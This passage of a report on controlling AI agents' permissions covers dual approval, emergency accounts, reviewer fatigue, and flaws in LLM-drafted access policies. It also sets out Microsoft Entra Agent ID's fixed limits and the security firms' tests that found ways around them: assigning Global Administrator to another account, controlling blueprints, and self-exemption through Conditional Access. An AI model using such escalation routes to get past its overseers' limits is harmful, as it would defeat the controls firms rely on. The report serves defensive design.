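| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Define and enforce who may make changes | No agent holds the key to the live policy |
| CM-5(4), dual authorization | Require two authorised people for chosen changes | The controller and a security officer both approve |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Divide duties that one person should not combine | Neither approver pays refunds |

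A second approver protects against one person's dishonesty, stolen password or carelessness. If each approver misses one bad proposal in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. But if the second approver sees the first one's signature and assumes the proposal has been checked properly, the rate stays close to one in five. The service could therefore hide the first decision until the second approver has made theirs. NIST suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

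An agent should not count as one of the two people who approve a policy change. Two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, and one planted text could mislead both. An agent can still review a proposal first, as GitLab's does, as long as its approval does not replace a person's.

The firm could require two people to approve any change that loosens a tenant rule or affects who may edit the policy, and one person to approve the rest. Requiring two people for every change would waste their time.

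### Emergency access

Some changes are too urgent to wait for two approvals. If agents start paying fraudulent refunds at night, the person on call should be able to stop all refunds without a second approval. Such a restriction should expire after a few hours unless somebody renews it.

Restoring access is riskier because it loosens the policy. A bad rule might lock out everyone who could repair it, or the policy service might fail. If regulators require the controls, Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking all agents the only acceptable default while the service is down. The firm then needs an account that works independently of the policy, as MemClaw's administrator key does.

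Using the emergency account should alert several people immediately and create a record stored where the account cannot change it. In NIST's catalogue of controls, AC-2(2) automatically disables or removes emergency accounts after a set time, and AC-3(10) provides for an audited override of access controls. After the emergency, somebody who did not use the account should review each change, and any change without normal approval should lapse.

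An agent must not be able to declare an emergency that gives it wider rights. Otherwise, a customer's email claiming an emergency could be enough to bypass the procedure.

### Approvers who do not read

The approval step protects the firm only if approvers understand what they are approving. Most evidence on this comes from people approving agents' individual actions, and it is discouraging.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for them to decide. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows anything in the script.

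More approval prompts do not necessarily mean more oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. It also reports that experienced Claude Code users both approved actions automatically and interrupted the agent more often. Some may have replaced routine approval with watching for trouble, which would be a reasonable way to use limited attention. Watching for trouble works less well for policy changes, because their harm may appear only weeks later.

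A firm can expect fewer policy changes than agent actions, but the number may still be large. If 300 agents each propose one change a week and a careful review takes ten minutes, the reviews take 50 hours a week. One reviewer could not keep up and would probably start approving proposals after a glance. Automatic comparison can reduce the work by rejecting proposals that break a fixed limit and grouping those that have the same effect.

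According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on one line. The controller would learn little from a similar line of Cedar code, but could judge the change much more easily from a list of the 30 past refunds it would have allowed.

The firm could also test how carefully its approvers review proposals by occasionally submitting one with a known fault. If the controller accepts a rule that allows refunds to any account, the service discards it and records the miss. The firm could then make its own estimate of how many bad proposals get through.

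### Errors in policies drafted by language models

Careful review matters because language models often make mistakes when they draft policies. Their accuracy depends heavily on the model, the task and what researchers count as correct.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 200 requirements written in English, supplying the vocabulary needed for each Cedar policy. The policies that the model wrote directly allowed exactly the right requests in 132 cases (66%). A system that first fixed a target and then used a solver to check each draft against it raised this to 178 (89%). The paper also cites a 2025 study of models reconstructing existing policies, in which reasoning models matched the original in 93.7% of cases and other models in 45.8%.

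In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) found much lower rates for Rego, another policy language. A single prompt produced a policy that passed all checks for 15.3% of 372 statements, and a multi-step process did so for 50.3%. The single prompt produced no policy for 295 statements, but 74% of the 77 policies it did produce passed. Missing policies are inconvenient but less dangerous than wrong ones, which can let an agent do something forbidden. The checks included tests that the system generated itself, so passing them does not prove that a policy is correct.

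The kinds of error matter as much as their number. In the single-prompt condition, only three of eight policies meant to forbid something contained an active deny rule. Others permitted nothing by default, which looks similar but does not override a permission elsewhere. The model also dropped conditions, such as a requirement that people see only their own records. Losing the condition about duplicate charges in the refund proposal would be the same kind of error. These samples are tiny, but the mistakes are easy to overlook because the resulting code is still valid, only shorter than it should be.

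Checking the draft against an approved target helps only if the target is right. AutoCedar's target states which requests the policy must allow and which it may allow. The system builds the target from small pieces that a reviewer, either a person or a model, approves. Of the 197 policies the system completed, 19 were wrong, and all 19 passed the solver's checks. In 16 of those cases, the target required the policy to allow requests that the correct policy would deny. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested how well people review these targets.

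Another method translates the finished policy back into English and compares it with the original statement. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that this found 26 of 31 remaining errors. The five it missed stayed close to the original wording but dropped a condition or named the wrong object. A human reader would probably miss many of the same errors, so the firm should also test drafts on past requests.

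These experiments measure how well models translate a requirement that somebody has already chosen. An agent that proposes a policy also chooses the requirement, and it may choose the wrong one even if its Cedar code is perfect.

### Delay and broad permissions

A slow approval procedure can weaken the policy it is meant to protect. If the refund proposal takes three weeks to approve, the support manager may ask for a much higher limit of $5,000 next time to avoid going through the procedure again.

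We lack direct evidence about slow policy changes, but people do respond to frequent action prompts in this way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that some users turned off all confirmations to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, not growing trust. Vendors should therefore be careful about granting an agent more permissions based on a history of approvals.

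*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between giving repeated approvals and relying on an automated reviewer whose decisions they could not understand.

GitLab disputes that review only adds bureaucracy. It argues that a shared prompt with an owner is faster to change, because one edit for everyone replaces many separate ones. That seems plausible for spreading a change after approval, but it doesn't help if the owner takes weeks to respond.

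A firm could set a deadline for each decision and pass overdue proposals to another approver. Silence should never count as approval, or an agent could get a bad rule accepted by submitting it during a holiday. While a proposal is waiting, a manager could grant a narrow, temporary exception, such as permission to refund 20 named customers within a week.

People can also approve a range in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* quotes Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. The firm could similarly let an agent set the refund limit anywhere between $300 and $500 without further approval. This relaxes the self-limit condition, since an agent could raise its own limit, but only up to the $500 that a person had approved. The service that enforces the range would have to be outside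 the agent's control, because neither a sandbox nor a range offers protection if the agent can change it.

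## Fixed limits on administrator agents in Microsoft Entra

Careful reviewers still approve some bad changes, so a firm may want certain grants to fail even after an administrator has approved them. A ceiling is a fixed upper limit on the rights an agent can hold, and it blocks any grant above that limit, whoever makes it. With a suitable ceiling, the hypothetical firm's owner could not give the administrator agent the right to appoint other administrators, even with every right in the tenant.

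The most detailed public example is Agent ID, the part of Microsoft Entra that gives AI agents their own identities. Many firms use Entra to sign in their staff and software and to control what those users and programs can access. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*, Agent ID became generally available on 1 May 2026.

Microsoft explains that many powerful rights in Entra are designed for careful human administrators. An agent with the same rights could delete users or change security settings quickly and at scale. Microsoft therefore blocks agents in every tenant from receiving some rights. Customers can't remove these limits, even if an administrator is deceived into trying.

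### Blueprints, principals and agent identities

Before Agent ID, software in Entra usually acted through a service principal, the account that represents an application in one tenant. A study by the security company Compass Security describes how Agent ID divides an agent's account into several parts.

| Part | Purpose | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Template for one kind of agent | Credentials, and the list of permissions its agents may inherit |
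| Blueprint principal | The blueprint's record in one tenant | Permissions approved for its agents, and the right to create agents |
| Agent identity | The main account of one agent | Its own roles and permissions |
| Agent user | Optional second account, for services that expect a person | Group memberships and roles |

The hypothetical firm could create one blueprint for its support fleet and use it to create fifty agent identities. When a support agent starts work, its software signs in with the blueprint's credential, requests a token for that agent, and exchanges the token for access to a service such as email.

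The firm can give each of the fifty agents different permissions, but they all depend on the blueprint's credentials. An attacker who obtains one of these credentials can act as any of the fifty. Datadog Security Labs points out that the attacker can also act as agents made from the same blueprint in other firms' tenants.

An agent can also inherit permissions. The blueprint specifies which permissions its agents may inherit, and an administrator in the tenant approves permissions for the blueprint principal. Only permissions that meet both conditions reach the agent:

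```
effective permissions = granted directly to the agent
                        ∪ (inheritable ∩ approved for the principal)
```

The symbol `∪` means "combined with". Suppose the support blueprint lets its agents inherit the rights to read user profiles and groups, but the administrator has approved only the right to read user profiles. Every support agent can then read user profiles. If the blueprint lets agents inherit every right for a given service, all fifty agents automatically receive each right the administrator later approves for that service.

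Semperis, another security company, found that the test version of Microsoft's programming interface showed inherited permissions on the agent identity, but the stable version did not. An auditor using the stable version could conclude that a powerful agent had almost no rights.

### What Microsoft blocks

Agents can receive rights through directory roles, Microsoft Graph permissions and Azure roles, and the ceiling treats each of these differently.

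A directory role is a bundle of administrative rights over the tenant. Microsoft publishes a list of roles that agents may hold, and in June 2026 it had 84 entries. The list excludes Global Administrator, which controls nearly everything in a tenant; Privileged Role Administrator, which can assign roles to others; and User Administrator.

Agents also can't hold custom roles, which customers design. Otherwise, a firm could copy the rights of a blocked role into a new role and give that to an agent. But the ban also prevents the firm from designing a narrower role for an agent, so it may have to choose a standard role that includes rights the agent doesn't need. Agents can't join role-assignable groups either, because membership could give them a role indirectly.

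Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs read and change data in Microsoft's services. Here, Microsoft lists what it blocks instead of what it allows. Microsoft names 59 blocked permissions, including these:

| What the permission covers | Examples of blocked permissions |
|---|---|
| Roles and permissions | `RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory`, `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All` |
| All applications | `Application.ReadWrite.All` |
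| All users and the ways they sign in | `User.ReadWrite.All`, `UserAuthenticationMethod.ReadWrite.All` |
| Creating agents and blueprints | `AgentIdentity.Create`, `AgentIdentityBlueprint.Create` |
| Broad access to files and chats | `Files.ReadWrite.All`, `Chat.Read.All` |

The list contained the same 59 names in January and late May 2026. Microsoft also blocks certain permissions from being inherited, so an agent cannot get them through a blueprint.

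Azure roles govern cloud resources such as databases and stores of passwords. Microsoft recommends limiting an agent's role to the specific resource it needs, but does not describe a list of blocked Azure roles.

The ceiling is especially useful because agents can ask for more access themselves. An administrator can assemble an access package, a bundle of roles, groups and permissions with its own rules for approval and expiry. According to Semperis, an agent can request one on its own. If a malicious email leads the support agent to request a package, a tired approver may well accept, but the ceiling limits the damage.

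### Powerful roles that agents may still hold

Microsoft describes the roles available to agents as lower-privileged, such as reader roles. But the list also includes SharePoint Administrator, Billing Administrator and Exchange Administrator, which manages a firm's email system. An agent can even be a Customer LockBox Access Approver, a role that exists to approve requests from Microsoft's support staff to see the customer's data.

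Semperis tried to assign roles to agent users, the optional second accounts. It succeeded with three of the 32 roles that Microsoft marks as privileged: Global Reader, Security Reader and AI Administrator. It also assigned several unmarked roles that it considers just as sensitive in practice, including Exchange Administrator.

The AI Administrator role matters most to who may write the rules for agents. Microsoft's March notice, *AI Admin RBAC updates* (2026), gave holders of the role the power to create, change and delete agents and manage their credentials. They can also approve permissions for applications and agents across the tenant. The main exception is Graph application permissions, which let software act without a signed-in user and still require approval from a Global Administrator or Privileged Role Administrator.

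Microsoft made this change so that routine work on agents no longer required the much more powerful Global Administrator role. That is sensible for human staff, but the expanded role can also be assigned to agents. Any agent that already held it would have gained the new rights without anyone making a new grant.

*Ai Administrator* (2026), a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that in June the documentation began to describe the role as covering the full lifecycle of agents and blueprints. The role therefore grew in 2026, and it could still be assigned to agents.

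### Compass Security's tests

Compass Security tested the fixed limits over about two weeks and published its results in June 2026. It tried to give an agent 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Entra blocked 97 and allowed the other 944.

The low share of blocked permissions, about 9%, is not a fault in itself, because most permissions are narrow. The more important finding is that Compass classed six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous. Two of them closely resemble permissions that Microsoft blocks:

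| Blocked | Allowed in the tests | What the allowed permission can still do |
|---|---|---|
| `Application.ReadWrite.All` | `Application.ReadUpdate.All` | Add credentials to existing applications |
| `RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory` | `RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory` | Assign directory roles |

The other four concern eligibility for directory roles and access to privileged groups.

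In one demonstration, Compass used an agent with the role-assigning permission to make an ordinary user account a Global Administrator. The agent never held that role, so the block on Global Administrator worked as Microsoft describes. But the block only limits which roles an agent can hold, so the agent could still assign the role to another account.

A highly privileged administrator would have to grant the agent this permission first, so not every agent could take over a tenant. But the ceiling does not protect against an administrator granting it by mistake, which is part of its purpose.

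Compass also gave agents Azure roles, including Owner, and found no restrictions. Owner gives full control of a resource and lets its holder grant access to others. If the resource stores the password of a more powerful account, an agent could use that account to get past the limits on its own account, as in Irregular's backup test.

### An agent with the AI Administrator role

Compass ran about 460 further tests of who could change blueprints, their principals and agent identities, and only 60 attempts succeeded. Two older roles for managing applications could not control the new agent objects. Much of the separation between agents and other software therefore worked.

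Holders of AI Administrator, however, could perform every action that Compass tested on a blueprint, such as adding credentials, adding owners and changing which permissions agents inherit. A blueprint's owners could do the same to that blueprint. So could holders of Agent ID Administrator, a role for managing agents, but Microsoft does not let agents hold that role.

Suppose the hypothetical firm gives its administrator agent the AI Administrator role so that it can register new agents. If the role works for an agent as it does for a person, the administrator agent could act as any agent made from the firm's own blueprints. Its real authority would then include the rights of all those agents:

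```
real authority = own rights ∪ rights of every agent whose blueprint it controls
```

The administrator agent could use one of those agents to create a Global Administrator if that agent could assign directory roles, but not otherwise. If the permission to assign roles were missing, the administrator agent could not approve it itself, because the AI Administrator role does not cover Graph application permissions.

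Compass does not report repeating its blueprint tests with an agent holding the role. Microsoft may apply an extra check in that case, and a firm could find out in a test tenant. Until it does, it should assume that an agent with AI Administrator can use the combined rights of every agent it manages.

Taking the role away might not undo the damage. If the administrator agent had added a credential to the support blueprint, whoever held that credential could keep using it until somebody deleted it. Microsoft says audit logs do not distinguish agents from other identities by default, so an investigator has to look up the identity behind each suspicious action, which could slow the investigation.

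Compass warns that its findings may become outdated because Agent ID is changing quickly. Microsoft has already added Security Reader to its list of allowed roles, which omitted it during the tests even though agents could hold it. Compass left out Conditional Access, Entra's rules about when an identity may gain access. These rules could block some attacks.

### Blueprints from outside the firm

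A blueprint principal can always create more agents. Compass found this permission in the principal's tokens even when the administrator's screen didn't show it. Microsoft blocks agent identities from holding the same permission, so ordinary agents can't create more agents, but anyone with the blueprint's credential can still create them.

That person may work elsewhere, because a software supplier can keep a blueprint and its credentials in its own tenant while its customers approve the blueprint in theirs. An attacker can pose as such a supplier. TechRadar's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* describes a demonstration by researchers at the security company Proofpoint, who found that one approved blueprint can support up to 250 agent identities.

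The ceiling still applies to each of the 250 agents, and each inherits only permissions that somebody in the victim's firm approved. Their number mainly makes them harder to remove. If the firm deletes one suspicious agent, the attacker can create another, so the firm needs to cut off the blueprint itself.

### The role that reached beyond agents

Permission to manage agents can accidentally extend to other software. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how this happened with a role Microsoft created specifically for agents.

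According to Microsoft's documentation, the Agent ID Administrator role covered only agents and their blueprints. In February 2026, Silverfort, an identity security company, discovered that someone with this role could become the owner of almost any application's service principal and then act as that application. In its demonstration, a test user took over a service principal that held the Global Administrator role, which gives control of the whole tenant.

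Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March, and Microsoft confirmed on 9 April that it had fully released a fix. Holders of the role can no longer change the owners of service principals that don't belong to agents. The demonstration used a person's account, and Silverfort reports no attacks that exploited the flaw.

Silverfort thinks the cause lies in how Microsoft built agent identities. They are a special type of service principal, the type of object that ordinary applications use. A check that should have tested whether an object was an agent may have tested only whether it was a service principal, and so accepted ordinary applications as well as agents.

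Semperis examined this shared design and found that an agent identity in Microsoft's data model inherits more than 40 properties from the ordinary service principal. These include fields for passwords and certificates, which agent identities are not allowed to have, so separate checks have to reject any attempt to fill those fields. Agent users likewise inherit from ordinary user accounts, so every part of Entra that handles users has to apply the special limits on agents.

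Building on existing objects let Microsoft reuse sign-in systems, logs and permissions that have had years of testing. But the fixed limit then consists of many separate checks, and one missing check can leave a gap. Semperis groups the flaw with several older ones in which the right to manage some applications extended to more powerful ones.

Such a gap would matter in most firms. Silverfort found at least one privileged service principal in about 99% of the customer tenants it examined. Just over half of the tenants used agent identities, and almost half of those tenants had more than 100 agent identities.

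### Every right that leads to a forbidden one

A ceiling has to cover more than the rights a firm wants to keep from agents. It must also cover every right that can lead to one of them, as in the earlier analysis of which roles an agent could reach. A firm can work backwards from the forbidden right:

```
dangerous = {Global Administrator}
repeat until nothing changes:
    add every right that lets its holder
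        obtain a right in dangerous,
        give one to somebody else, or
        act as an identity that has one
block every right in dangerous
```

The condition about giving a right to somebody else is necessary because of Compass's demonstration. The condition about acting as another identity covers control over applications and blueprints. This table applies the procedure to some of Entra's rights:

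| How the right leads to Global Administrator | Blocked for agents | Allowed for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns the role | `RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory` | `RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory` |
| Can control an application that assigns it | `Application.ReadWrite.All` | `Application.ReadUpdate.All` |
| Can control an agent that assigns it | `AgentIdentityBlueprint.ReadWrite.All` | AI Administrator |

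In each row, Microsoft blocks one right but allows another that may have the same result. `AgentIdentityBlueprint.AddRemoveCreds.All`, which lets its holder add credentials to blueprints, also deserves checking. Compass treats it as highly privileged, but it is not among the 59 permissions Microsoft blocks.

The published list may also allow an agent to change rules that apply to it. Silverfort finds privileged applications by searching for nine high-impact Graph permissions, seven of which are on Microsoft's blocked list. The other two are the role-assigning permission from Compass's demonstration and `Policy.ReadWrite.ConditionalAccess`, which lets its holder change Conditional Access policies. Those policies can apply to agents, so an agent with this permission might be able to exempt itself. Compass does not name this permission in its results, and a firm should test whether Entra would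 grant it.

The last two rows of the table depend on the tenant. The right to add credentials to applications leads to Global Administrator only if an application in the tenant has that role or can assign it. Microsoft can't know this for every customer. Since nearly all of Silverfort's customers had a privileged service principal, it would be safer to treat the right as dangerous in every tenant.

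Blocking everything on the path would also prevent useful work. A firm might want an agent to replace applications' passwords before they expire, which requires the right to add credentials. Entra could let the agent add them only to applications that have no permissions the agent lacks. This applies the subset condition by treating a new credential as a grant of everything the application can do.

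Lists of allowed rights are generally safer than lists of blocked ones, because a new right stays unavailable until someone has considered it. Microsoft uses a list of allowed items for directory roles but not for Graph permissions. But someone must review the list of allowed roles again whenever Microsoft adds rights to a role on it, as it did with AI Administrator.

In October 2026, Microsoft announced another kind of limit, called Dynamic Permissions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) reports that agents would receive only the authority needed for an approved task, and only while it lasts. Organisation-wide policies would also keep an agent from obtaining authority that its user lacks, and important actions could require human approval.

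The limit based on the user's authority, like any intersection of rights, does little when the user is a Global Administrator. The limit on the task might still stop the agent, but only if the task is narrow, so a firm would also need the fixed limit.

### Ceilings on AWS and Google Cloud

On AWS and Google Cloud, customers can set their own upper limits on permissions. AWS's permissions boundaries limit individual identities. Its service control policies cap the permissions of all identities in an organisation's member accounts, even if an account's administrator grants them more. Service control policies do not restrict the organisation's management account, so an agent should not run there.

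Google Cloud has deny policies, which override any role that grants the same permission. A firm can apply one to the whole organisation and name the accounts its agents use, although not every permission can be denied this way. Google's principal access boundary policies limit which resources an identity can access, whatever its roles allow.

These general tools can close gaps in Microsoft's fixed list. For example, a firm could forbid its agents to create credentials for other identities or change anyone's permissions. But the firm has to identify the dangerous rights itself and, as with permissions boundaries, deny its agents the right to edit these limits.
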